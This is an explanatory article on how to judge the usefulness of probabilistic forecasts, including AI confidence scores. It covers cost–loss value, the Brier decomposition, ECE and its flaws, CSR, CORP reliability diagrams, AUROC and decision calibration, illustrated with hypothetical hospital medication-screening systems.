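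According to Millard and colleagues, decision curve analysis is now the main method for judging whether a clinical prediction model is useful. Guidelines that refer to it include TRIPOD+AI, which sets out what researchers should report about such models, whether they use traditional statistics or machine learning. Millard and colleagues still advise looking at true and false positives separately, since models with the same net benefit can lead doctors to treat very different numbers of people. System B needs 200 checks per thousand orders to reach its net benefit of 0.067. A system that found 67 harmful orders per thousand with no false alarms would have the same net benefit with only 67 checks, which a short-staffed pharmacy would much prefer.

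### Where the simple model needs changing

The cost–loss model assumes that acting prevents the whole loss, that the user is indifferent to risk, and that the user has only two possible actions. The first assumption is the easiest to relax. Richardson lets each combination of action and outcome have its own cost and derives a new threshold, the cost of acting divided by the part of the loss that acting prevents. The formula for V stays the same, with this ratio in place of α.

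This change can turn V from negative to positive. Suppose a pharmacist's check catches only half of the harmful orders. For the cautious user with a C/L of 0.02, the threshold doubles to 0.04. In units of L, checking all 1,000 orders now costs 20 for the checks and 50 for the mistakes they miss, for a total of 70. The total is 64 with System B and would be 52 with perfect forecasts. V rises from −0.22 to 0.33 because the checks the pharmacist skips when using System B are less useful than the original model assumed.

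For users who dislike risk, the evaluator needs to make a similar adjustment by replacing money with utility, which measures how good or bad each outcome is to that user. Richardson shows that the same formula for V still holds. The formula does not cover losses that compound, such as one that puts the user out of business, because earlier decisions then change the consequences of later ones.

The rule also assumes that users can take the precaution as often as it requires. A pharmacy may have time for only 100 checks a day. Millard and colleagues note that when capacity is fixed, it may be better to choose the threshold by the number of cases it selects. For the pharmacy, the evaluator can rank the orders by their stated probability, take the top 100 and count how many are harmful.

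Many decisions offer more than two actions. In Raeth and Ludwig's wind-power task, a producer chooses among eleven actions: promising the grid one of ten levels of output, or turning the turbines off. Promising more brings in more money, but a shortfall means buying expensive power from elsewhere. For such decisions, the evaluator can write down the cost of every action under every outcome and assume that the user picks the action with the lowest expected cost according to the forecast. The resulting average cost is used as E_forecast. V is the special case with two actions and the cost–loss table.

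Raeth and Ludwig also check whether the user's actual costs match the costs the forecast led them to expect, which V leaves out. With System B and an α of 0.02, the hospital would expect costs of 4 for its checks and 8 for missed orders, since the software puts 800 orders at 1%. The expected total of 12 is well below the 20 it would cost to check everything, but the actual total is 24.

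## How to tell unreliable confidence from uninformative confidence

System A was worth nothing to any user, and System B made some users worse off. The hospital could repair System B's probabilities by correcting them against its log of past orders. That correction wouldn't help System A, whose probabilities already match the observed frequency of harm but are the same for every order. Relative economic value shows both failures but not their causes. Meteorologists find the causes by splitting the Brier score into parts.

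### Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score

Allan Murphy published the standard decomposition of the Brier score in 1973 with a long derivation. Siegert later found a much shorter one in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. The
 result also follows in two steps from the algebra we used to show why hedging does not improve the expected score.

Sort the cases into groups that share a stated probability. For group k, let f_k be the stated probability, p_k the observed frequency of the event and w_k the group's share of all cases. The outcome is 1 in a fraction p_k of the group and 0 in the rest, so the group's mean squared difference is

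$$p_k(1-f_k)^2 + (1-p_k)f_k^2 = (f_k-p_k)^2 + p_k(1-p_k).$$

The Brier score is the weighted average of this quantity over the groups. The first term on the right compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies, and the second does not involve the stated probabilities.

The next step brings in the base rate o, which is the weighted average of the p_k. Expanding the squares gives

$$\sum_k w_k\,p_k(1-p_k) = o - \sum_k w_k p_k^2, \qquad \sum_k w_k(p_k-o)^2 = \sum_k w_k p_k^2 - o^2.$$

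Adding these two equations and rearranging shows that the average of p_k(1−p_k) equals o(1−o) minus the spread of the p_k around o. The Brier score is therefore

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(f_k-p_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k-o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{o(1-o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Despite its name, the reliability term measures error, so lower is better. Resolution is subtracted, so higher is better. The uncertainty term depends only on how common the event is, so no forecaster can change it.

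System B's reliability term is 0.8 × (0.01 − 0.025)² + 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.40)² = 0.0082. Its resolution is 0.8 × (0.025 − 0.10)² + 0.2 × (0.40 − 0.10)² = 0.0225. The base rate is 10%, so the uncertainty term is 0.09 for all three systems.

| System | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.052 | 0.0082 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.0757 |
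| C | 0 | 0 | 0.0392 | 0.09 | 0.0508 |

System A has a better ECE than System B, even though it gives the pharmacist no way to tell one order from another. System B has the better Brier score because it gains more from separating the orders than it loses from misstating their risks.

Siegert's derivation expresses reliability and resolution as differences between Brier scores. If the hospital recalibrates System B by replacing 1% with 2.5% and 60% with 40%, the Brier score falls from 0.0757 to 0.0675, and the difference is the reliability term. A constant forecast of 10% scores 0.09, and the recalibrated system's improvement on that score is the resolution. Zhu and Ebert, at weather centres in the US and Australia, conclude that a statistical correction can in principle always restore reliability but cannot improve resolution. A hospital therefore needs labelled data to correct an unreliable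 system, but has to replace an uninformative one.

Because the reliability term squares each gap, System B's high group accounts for almost all of it. The gap of 1.5 points in the low group adds only 0.0002, yet the pharmacist with an α of 0.02 skipped 800 checks because of it. So a small reliability term does not show that very cautious users can trust a system.

Resolution also depends on the baseline the forecasts are compared with. The hospital may already check every order for blood thinners, and a system that reproduces this rule would have resolution without helping anyone. Siegert recommends comparing forecasts with whatever people would use without them. When testing forecasts of European summer temperatures, Siegert changed the baseline from the long-term average record to a simple forecast based on the previous summer. The resolution, measured by the continuous ranked probability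 score, fell from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees, although the forecasts had not changed.

Mixing different kinds of cases has a similar effect. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists, warns that pooled samples can make forecasts look more skilful than they are. If intensive care has a higher rate of harmful orders than other wards, a system that uses only the name of the ward will have some resolution across the hospital but none within a ward. The evaluator can detect this by computing the terms separately for each ward.

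### Low calibration error without information

Researchers have found real AI systems that closely resemble System A. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) studied Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images. The paper compared the confidence the model stated in words with a measure of confidence taken from its internal probabilities. On clean images, the model was right about 99% of the time and both measures stayed between 0.8 and 1, so both looked well calibrated.

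The study then measured discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Internal confidence scored 0.92 and stated confidence scored 0.49. The model made few errors, so these figures are less certain than they look, but the gap between them is very large.

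*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) applied Murphy's decomposition to three confidence signals from language models. The ECE was 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for an internal signal and 0.043 for a behavioural signal based on consensus. These differences were too small to rank the signals, though the researchers had predicted that the behavioural signal would be the best calibrated. However, the behavioural signal's resolution was more than double that of stated confidence. The pooled comparison used different questions for each signal, which may account for part of the gap in resolution.

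*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the opposite combination, high ECE with strong discrimination, in open language models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families. Confidence fell almost to zero where accuracy was low and jumped almost to one where accuracy passed a certain level. Someone with labelled data could recalibrate such a signal and make good use of it.

The ICLR Blogposts essay treats calibration and error detection as separate properties for this reason. Murphy's terms show this separation in the essay's four models of an image classifier's confidence. The classifier is right half the time, so the uncertainty term is 0.25 for all four.

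| Confidence on each half of the images | Accuracy on each half | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 60% and 40% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 80% and 20% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

The overconfident model has the worst Brier score of the four, even worse than the constant forecast, but it ties for the highest resolution. An evaluator who looked only at the Brier score would discard a model that just needs recalibration.

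The essay's mathematical argument is about thresholds. If someone transforms a score but keeps the cases in the same order, they can still make every decision the old score allowed by using a different cut-off. Anyone with labelled cases can find that cut-off by trial, so calibration adds nothing to the decisions they can reach.

Calibration matters when labels are missing, because a calibrated system's average confidence estimates its accuracy, and its probabilities can be compared directly with a threshold such as α. In the essay's overconfident case, a user who wanted 80% accuracy and trusted the stated figures would accept all the images, because their average confidence is 0.8, but actual accuracy would be 50%. Similarly, a bank that lends based on predicted default rates will turn away profitable customers if those rates are too high and lend at a loss if they are too low.

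This is the basis of the essay's criticism of Guo and colleagues, who want networks to indicate when they are likely to be wrong and present calibrated confidence as the way to do it. Calibration supports decisions about averages, such as whether a classifier is accurate enough to install, but their examples call for decisions about single cases. According to the essay, later papers also offer calibration for decisions about single cases. One motivates it with the example of a dark-skinned patient who has a 40% risk of cancer but whom a model classifies as healthy with 98% confidence. A perfectly calibrated model could make that mistake if enough other patients with the same score were healthy.

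### Confident errors that an average hides

ECE can also stay low when a system makes a few errors with near certainty. One error among N predictions can add at most 1/N to the ECE, however confident the system was. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, propose a measure that gives such errors much more weight, the Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR):

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{wrong } i}\frac{1}{1-\text{conf}_i}$$

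The sum covers only the wrong predictions, and conf is the confidence in the predicted label. In a calibrated system, a share 1 − c of the predictions with confidence c are wrong, and each error adds 1/(1 − c) to the sum. Every prediction therefore adds 1 on average, so the CSR is about 1. A higher CSR suggests overconfidence.

Suppose one of 1,000 predictions is wrong despite a confidence of 99.99%. The error adds no more than 0.001 to the ECE but adds 10 to the CSR. A calibrated system would need 10,000 predictions at that confidence to make one such error on average, ten times as many as the test contains, and the CSR is named after this ratio. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that for any dataset with at least one wrong prediction, some assignment of confidences keeps the ECE below 1/N while pushing the CSR above any chosen number.

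Systems A and C have a CSR of 1. System B in effect labels 800 orders safe with 99% confidence and 200 harmful with 60% confidence. Its 20 missed orders count 100 each and its 120 false alarms count 2.5 each, so

$$\text{CSR}_B = \frac{20 \times 100 + 120 \times 2.5}{1000} = 2.3.$$

The low group contributes 2.0 of this, but would contribute only 0.8 if it were calibrated. The high group contributes 0.3, compared with 0.2 if calibrated. By this measure, nearly all of System B's overconfidence is in its low group, whereas most of its ECE comes from the high group. The CSR is more useful here to a hospital that worries about missed harmful orders.

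Chance is an unlikely explanation for System B's score. The CSR of a calibrated system has a standard deviation of about

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{c_i}{1-c_i}},$$

where c_i is the confidence in prediction i and the sum covers right and wrong predictions alike. For System B this is 0.28, so 2.3 lies more than four standard deviations above 1. It is a separate matter whether the error harms a particular user. Calibration predicts 8 harmful orders in the low group, while the user with an α of 0.02 breaks even at 16, and the observed 20 is much further from 8 than from 16.

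Martin-Maroto and colleagues convert the number of standard deviations into a "risk probability", which is one minus a p-value. A figure of 95% therefore means that a calibrated system would reach a CSR that high only 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% probability that the system is overconfident.

They then applied the measure to XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, on 15 datasets. They compared its raw confidence with its confidence after two kinds of recalibration. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, and isotonic regression fits a step function that replaces the scores with observed frequencies.

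| Confidence used | Datasets with CSR more than 1 standard deviation above 1 | More than 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 6 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| After isotonic regression | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| After Platt scaling | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

A calibrated system should exceed one standard deviation about 16% of the time, or on two or three datasets out of 15, so the result for Platt scaling is not worrying. Isotonic regression fails at the ends of the scale. If the highest-scoring cases in the fitting data all had the same outcome, it assigns them a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and one later exception produces an enormous CSR. A developer who chooses isotonic regression because it lowers ECE could make the system more dangerous to trust.

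The CSR also has weaknesses. It is an average, so underconfidence in one group can cancel overconfidence in another. It cannot handle a confidence of exactly 1, and one extreme error can dominate it. It also gives System A a perfect 1. Martin-Maroto and colleagues therefore pair it with confidence-weighted accuracy, the share of a system's total confidence that falls on correct predictions. For a constant forecast, this equals ordinary accuracy.

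### How bins, sample size and labels change the result

Most AI systems give nearly every case a different probability, so the evaluator has to choose the bins before computing an ECE, and that choice can determine the result. Suppose a bin holds equal numbers of forecasts at 10% and 20%, and harm occurs in 20% of the cases forecast at 10% and in 10% of the cases forecast at 20%. The average forecast and the observed frequency are both 15%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though the system ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

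*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows how unstable the results can be with real forecasts. It plots observed against forecast frequencies of rain in Niamey, Niger, over one rainy season, and the plot changes drastically as the number of bins goes from 9 to 10 to 11. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) quotes a warning from other statisticians that the free choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results", on purpose or not.

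Small samples inflate the ECE because it adds up absolute gaps, so random deviations above and below the true frequency do not cancel between bins. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system is tested on cases that all have a risk close to 10%, with 20 cases in each bin. The observed frequency in a bin will miss 10% by about five points on average, so the ECE will be about 0.05, as bad as System B's. With 2,000 cases per bin, it would be about 0.005. Comparing two systems' ECEs therefore makes little sense unless the tests had similar sizes and used the same bins. Using fewer bins reduces the noise but lets more real errors cancel within each bin.

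Murphy's terms also depend on how the forecasts are binned. If forecasts within a bin differ, replacing them with their average changes the Brier score slightly, and the three terms no longer add up to the original score. Siegert avoids this by defining the terms as differences between scores, but they still depend on the method of recalibration. For 27 yearly forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the previous one, the reliability term was 0.022 with five bins and 0.010 with a smooth curve. The bins fitted the few observations more closely and so made the forecasts look less reliable.

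The ECE that Guo and colleagues popularised uses only the confidence in the top answer, so it can miss errors in the other probabilities. Imagine a system that classifies orders as safe, wrongly dosed or dangerous in combination with another drug, and always gives these labels 90%, 9% and 1%. If 90% of the orders are safe, its top-answer ECE is zero, even if the other 10% are all dangerous combinations, ten times the predicted share.

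Top-answer scoring can also hide useful information. System C labels 940 orders safe with 95% confidence and 60 harmful with 88.3% confidence. Its confidence has a resolution of only 0.0003 as a forecast of whether the label is correct, because the system is about equally accurate in both groups. The same output has a resolution of 0.039 as a forecast of harm. The evaluator should score the event that the user acts on, which for the pharmacist is harm.

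### Why sharp forecasts need not have resolution

Forecasts near 0% or 100% look informative, and meteorologists call a set of such forecasts sharp. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so anyone can produce it without looking at outcomes. If a program gave a 100% probability of harm to 100 of the hospital's orders picked at random and 0% to the rest, its forecasts would be as sharp as possible, but harm would follow in about 10% of each group. The resolution would be zero, the reliability term 0.09 and the Brier score 0.18, twice System A's.

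Sharpness and resolution coincide only for calibrated forecasts. In that case f_k equals p_k in every group, and the resolution formula becomes the spread of the stated probabilities around the base rate. Statisticians have long advised forecasters to be as sharp as they can while remaining calibrated. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, shows that this advice is a special case of a rule that also covers uncalibrated forecasts. Under that rule, forecasters should raise resolution and reduce miscalibration together, though Pohle adds that they may have to trade one against the other.

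Resolution measures the information in forecasts, whether or not the user knows how to extract it. Pohle imagines a forecaster who knows the expected value of a quantity but always reports it with the wrong sign. The forecasts are badly miscalibrated, yet they have as much resolution as correct ones, because anyone who noticed the mistake could undo it. A screening system that swapped its high and low scores would likewise keep its resolution while sending pharmacists to the wrong orders.

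### Reliability diagrams without arbitrary bins

A reliability diagram, the usual check for miscalibration, plots the observed frequency of an event against its stated probability. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, and points below it mean the event happened less often than stated. A histogram underneath shows how often the system used each probability, so System A would be easy to recognize by its single bar.

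Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan's CORP method removes the need to choose bins. It assumes, as most users already do, that a higher stated probability should not mean a lower actual risk. The method sorts the cases by stated probability and starts with each outcome, 0 or 1, as its own group. It then merges any group that has a higher frequency than the group to its right, until the frequencies never fall from left to right. For example, six orders with the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 end up with frequencies of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

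These merged groups are the bins, and their frequencies are the recalibrated probabilities. This technique, isotonic regression, also produced the dangerous certainties in the XGBoost tests, and the zeros and ones in this small example suggest how that can happen. It works well for diagnosing a system on past data, but developers should be wary of issuing its extreme values as new forecasts.

In the CORP analysis for Niamey, rain followed only 12.5% of the ensemble forecasts between 17% and 38%, and 48% of those between 40% and 81%. Dimitriadis and colleagues also use the recalibrated probabilities to compute a miscalibration term and a discrimination term. These equal Murphy's reliability and resolution for systems like A, B and C, which give a few distinct probabilities and have event frequencies that rise with them. The terms differ from Murphy's for a system that ranks cases backwards.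 CORP merges all of that system's cases into one group, so the discrimination term is zero and the whole fault appears as miscalibration. This suits an evaluator whose users will take a high score to mean a high risk.

A diagram should also show how much deviation chance could produce, and CORP offers two kinds of bands for this. Consistency bands surround the diagonal and show how far a calibrated system would stray from it in a sample that size. Confidence bands surround the estimated curve and show where the true frequencies probably lie. If System B were calibrated, 90% consistency bands would run from about 0.5% to 1.6% for its low group and from about 54% to 66% for its high group. The observed 2.5% and 40% are well outside these ranges. Both kinds of bands assume independent cases, so an evaluator with clustered data needs wider ones. A curve inside the consistency bands may also just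 mean that the test was small. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) extends CORP from yes-or-no events to forecasts of quantities.

In a 2023 paper, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues use CORP to compare four sets of day-ahead solar flare forecasts issued in 2016 and 2017. A constant forecast of the base rate would have scored 0.211.

| Source of forecast | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration |
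|---|---|---|---|---|
| US weather agency (NOAA) | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.144 | 0.138 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.172 | 0.158 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.184 | 0.177 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.193 | 0.159 |

A satellite operator who had to use the forecasts as issued would do better on this score with the Korean ones than with Dublin's. An operator who could recalibrate them first should prefer Dublin's, although the last column is somewhat optimistic because the correction uses the same flares as the test. The Korean forecasts also show the danger that the CSR addresses. Their miscalibration is among the lowest in the table, but at least once they gave zero probability to an outcome that then occurred.

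Recalibration methods can also lose information. In Niamey, the raw ensemble had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast. A standard statistical correction reduced the ensemble's miscalibration from 0.066 to 0.018, but also reduced its discrimination from 0.044 to 0.030. Some of this loss could be due to chance, since there were only 86 forecasts. An evaluator should compute both miscalibration and discrimination before and after any correction.

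### What ranking measures leave out

Many researchers now report AUROC for language models in addition to ECE or instead of it. *CALIBER* (2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) do so because a model that always states its average accuracy has a perfect ECE. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because models often state their confidence on a distorted scale. AUROC is reasonable for choosing a signal to recalibrate, but it cannot show whether people can use the stated numbers without recalibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged.

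For a system with two groups, AUROC is (1 + H − F)/2, where H and F are the hit rate and false-alarm rate from checking the higher group. This gives 0.50 for System A, 0.83 for System B and 0.76 for System C. If a developer divided all of System B's probabilities by ten, its AUROC would still be 0.83, but the pharmacist with an α of 0.10 would see no figure above 6% and check nothing, so the system's value would fall from 0.67 to 0.

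AUROC also ranks System B above System C, while resolution and the Brier score rank C above B. Neither order is right for every user. Once the hospital has recalibrated System B, users with an α between 0.025 and about 0.19 do better with System B, and those between 0.19 and 0.88 do better with System C. Because the better system depends on α, the two systems' ROC curves, which plot hit rate against false-alarm rate at every threshold, cross. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the ROC curves of any two calibrated forecasts cross exactly as often as the curves of users' costs. AUROC can't show a crossing because it reduces each ROC curve to a single number, the area under it.

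The risk–coverage curve is closer to an actual decision. The evaluator sorts the answers by confidence, keeps only the most confident share (the coverage) and plots the error rate among those kept (the risk). *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) uses this trade-off to show how many correct answers are withheld when confidence only weakly separates right answers from wrong ones. In its survey of factual question answering, AUROC usually fell between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, a model that was wrong 25% of the time had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring the error rate down to 5%. At an AUROC of 0.85, it had to withhold about 28%.

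For the pharmacy, coverage is the share of orders that go through unchecked. With time for 200 checks, the pharmacist finds 80 harmful orders using System B and about 60 using System C (53 in its high group and around 7 among 140 others picked at random). With time for only 60 checks, the pharmacist finds about 24 using System B and 53 using System C. These counts depend only on how the systems rank the orders, so they would be the same even if every stated probability were wrong. They apply to a hospital that sets its cut-off by workload or from labelled cases. A pharmacist who bases a decision on the "1%" beside an order also needs to know how often orders marked 1% turn out to be harmful.

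## How to decide how much calibration is needed

A hospital with a log of past orders can find a good cut-off by testing different values on those orders, even if the software's numbers are misleading. A clinic that has just bought the same software has no log to test on. Its staff can still work out α from their own costs, but they can compare the software's numbers with α only if those numbers are accurate probabilities of harm.

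Compiling a log is slow and expensive. Pharmacists had to check all 800 orders in System B's low group, which the software had marked as safe, and the 20 harmful orders they found only narrow the true rate to roughly 1.5% to 4%. A developer can do this work once on behalf of all buyers, without knowing any buyer's costs. That is the best practical argument for calibration, and a theorem supports it.

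### Why calibrated forecasts do no harm on average

Suppose that a system's forecasts are calibrated and that a user follows the cost–loss rule. When the stated probability p is above α, the user takes the precaution and pays α, in units of L. When p is α or less, the user does nothing and suffers the loss in a share p of the cases. In both situations the average expense is the smaller of α and p, so over all cases

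$$E_{\text{forecast}} = \mathbb{E}[\min(\alpha, p)].$$

The smaller of two numbers is never greater than either of them. The average of min(α, p) therefore cannot exceed α, and it cannot exceed the average of p. For calibrated forecasts, the average of p is the base rate o, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(\alpha, p)] \le \min(\alpha, \mathbb{E}[p]) = \min(\alpha, o) = E_{\text{base}}.$$

So V is at least 0 for every α. Qiao and Zhao (2025) note in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* that even with more than two actions to choose from, users who trust calibrated forecasts never do worse than they would with the base rate.

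The two sides are equal when all the forecasts fall on the same side of α, as System A's always do. Calibration keeps the value curve from falling below zero, but the curve rises above zero only if the forecasts differ from one another. At α = o, the saving works out as half the average distance between the forecasts and the base rate:

$$V_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|p - o|}{o(1-o)}.$$

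Resolution measures the same spread but squares the distances, which gives extra weight to a few extreme forecasts. System C therefore has more resolution than System B but a lower peak (0.52 against 0.67).

The guarantee holds only on average, so a calibrated system can still look harmful in a small test. It no longer holds if the cases change so much that the forecasts lose their calibration. It also covers only the comparison between the forecasts and the base rate. A pharmacist who already checks every order for blood thinners knows more than the base rate, and could do worse by dropping that habit to follow calibrated software.

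### Repairing System B

Recalibration replaces System B's 1% with 2.5% and its 60% with 40%. A pharmacist with an α of 0.02 now checks every order, which raises V from −0.22 to 0. One with an α of 0.50 now checks none, which raises V from −0.40 to 0. Neither could have done better by choosing a threshold in hindsight. Pharmacists with an α of 0.05 or 0.10 make the same decisions as before, so they get the same value.

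After the repair, V is positive for α between 0.025 and 0.40 and zero everywhere else. The most cautious users no longer lose by using the software, but they still gain nothing from it. To help someone with an α of 0.02, a system would have to identify a group of orders in which fewer than 2% are harmful, and relabelling System B's two groups cannot do that.

The corrected figures are also estimates. If the low group's true rate were 1.8%, the pharmacist with an α of 0.02 would be wrong to check those 800 orders, but would lose only 800 × (0.020 − 0.018) = 1.6 in units of L. A mistake about a group whose risk is close to the threshold causes little loss, because checking and not checking have nearly the same expected loss.

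### Which calibration errors cost anything

The same reasoning gives the exact price of miscalibration for a given user. If a group's stated probability f_k and its observed frequency p_k lie on the same side of α, the user takes the right action despite the error. If they lie on opposite sides, the user takes the wrong action and loses the difference between p_k and α in each case. The total loss is

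$$\text{loss from miscalibration} = \sum_{k:\ \alpha \text{ between } f_k \text{ and } p_k} w_k\,|p_k - \alpha|,$$

where w_k is the group's share of the cases. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) derive this expression in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, for any costs of right and wrong decisions. For System B it gives 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.004 at an α of 0.02 and 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 at 0.50. Per thousand orders that is 4 and 20, the amounts by which System B's expenses exceeded those of the base rate. Other users lose nothing from System B's errors unless their α lies in one of the two stretches where its value curve is negative.

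A large ECE can therefore be harmless to a particular user. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) describes a forecaster who gives a 40% chance of rain on days when it rains 20% of the time, and a 60% chance when it rains 80% of the time. The ECE is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts would not change their decisions. Someone with an α of 0.3 would take needless precautions on half the days.

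Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested how well the usual metrics predict the benefit of recalibration. In their task, a platform had to decide whether to treat a text as hate speech, where a miss damages the platform's reputation and a false alarm drives away users. They ran six pretrained language models on 14 datasets, with 11 decision thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99, and measured how much each model's decisions improved after isotonic regression. The loss estimated from the formula tracked the improvement closely, with a squared correlation of 0.88. ECE and three other measures of calibration error tracked it very poorly, since none of them depends on the threshold.

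Some researchers have tried to make ECE reflect the consequences of errors. *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* multiplies each bin's gap by one weight if the forecast is too high and by another if it is too low. In its example of a cancer detector tested on 100 patients, the ECE is 0.0675. Counting underestimates five times as heavily as overestimates raises the figure to 0.1275, and most of that comes from one bin of ten patients with a stated risk of 45% and an actual rate of 60%. With the same weights, System B's low group would contribute 0.06 and its high group 0.04, which better reflects a hospital's priorities. But with any such weights, the measure still counts errors that change no decision, such as System B's errors for a pharmacist with an α of 0.10.

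### Net harm in medicine

Medical statisticians have studied the cases in which errors do cross the threshold. Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, reduces the matter to two comparisons. A model is better than treating no one if the observed rate of the disease among the patients it flags is above the decision threshold. It is better than treating everyone if the rate among the patients it does not flag is below the threshold. The comparison for flagged patients follows from rewriting net benefit as

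$$\text{NB} = \frac{s}{1-\alpha}\,(r_{\text{flagged}} - \alpha),$$

where s is the share of patients flagged and r_flagged is the observed rate among them. For System B at 0.50, this is 0.2/0.5 × (0.40 − 0.50) = −0.04.

In 2015 Ben Van Calster and Andrew Vickers used simulations to show that a miscalibrated model can do worse than treating no one or treating everyone, and Hoessly explains why. A model that overestimates risk flags some patients whose true risk is below the threshold. Including them lowers the event rate in the flagged group, sometimes so far that treating no one would be better. This is most likely at thresholds above the base rate. If a model underestimates risk, it leaves some high-risk patients untreated, and treating everyone can be better. That is most likely at thresholds below the base rate, where cautious users set theirs. System B overestimates some risks and underestimates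 others, so it is exposed to both problems.

According to *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers*, researchers found in 2020 that QRISK-3, a widely used clinical score for the risk of heart disease and stroke, overestimated the risk of patients in England. Whether the overestimate harmed anyone depends on how many patients it moved across the threshold for treatment.

Hoessly also shows that a model can be miscalibrated and still do no net harm at any threshold. In the example, a model gives half of the patients a risk of 80% and the other half 20%, but the true rates are 90% and 10%. Because the model understates the difference between the groups, a user may miss some of the benefit but never does worse than with the base rate. Errors that exaggerate the difference, like System B's, can leave the user worse off than the base rate would.

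### Guarantees for users the developer does not know

A developer who sells one model to many buyers cannot check every buyer's threshold, but theorists have defined several calibration measures that cover families of users at once.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, consider a company that supplies a model of skin diseases to many clinics, each with its own treatments and costs. They call the model *decision calibrated* for a family of users if

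$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\hat{Y}, \delta(\hat{p}))] = \mathbb{E}[\ell(Y, \delta(\hat{p}))]$$

for every loss function ℓ and every decision rule δ that belong to users in the family. Here p̂ is the forecast, Ŷ is an imaginary outcome drawn from that forecast, and Y is the real outcome. The left side is the loss that users would expect if they believed the forecasts, and the right side is the loss they actually suffer.

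This condition assures each user that no other rule in the family would serve them better and that they can work out their average loss in advance. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls these assurances "no regrets" and "no surprises". A user can have the first without the second. With System B at an α of 0.05, the hospital takes the best available action on every order, but it misses more harmful orders than the forecasts implied, so its loss is 30 per thousand orders instead of the 18 it planned for. Recalibration removes the surprise without changing any of the hospital's decisions. Knowing the loss in advance matters most where outcomes arrive late or never, as Zhao and colleagues point out, such as when a hospital cannot follow up its patients.

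In their framework, calibrated confidence in the top answer protects the users who either accept the label or abstain, and for whom every wrong label is equally bad. Protecting all possible users requires calibrating the full list of probabilities, and the data needed for that can grow exponentially with the number of classes. If users choose among a limited number of actions, the data needed grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and classes. Zhao and colleagues' recalibration method for this case improved decisions on skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient.

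*U-calibration* corresponds directly to the value curve. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, define it as the most that any user with bounded gains and losses could lose by following the forecasts instead of the base rate. If it is zero, no user's value is negative. They prove that it is at most four times the calibration error when payoffs run from −1 to 1. They also prove that the worst loss among users with a single threshold is at least half the worst loss among all users. An evaluator can therefore judge everyone's risk fairly well from a curve over α, without examining complicated decisions one by one.

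Kleinberg and colleagues show that a good Brier score does not give the same protection. In their example, an event happens half of the time, and a forecaster always says 0% or 100% and is right in 80% of cases. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%. If we translate the example into the cost–loss model, a user with an α of 0.1 pays 0.15 per case by following the forecaster, but would pay only 0.10 by always taking the precaution. With perfect forecasts the user would pay 0.05, so V is −1.

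U-calibration ensures that no user does worse with the forecasts than with the base rate, but it doesn't ensure that every user benefits from the information in them. Hu and Wu describe a forecaster who says 25% before every case in which the event does not happen and 75% before every case in which it does. These forecasts leave no user worse off, but a user with an α of 0.1 takes the precaution every time, because both forecasts are above 0.1. That user gains nothing from the forecasts, even though they separate the cases perfectly.

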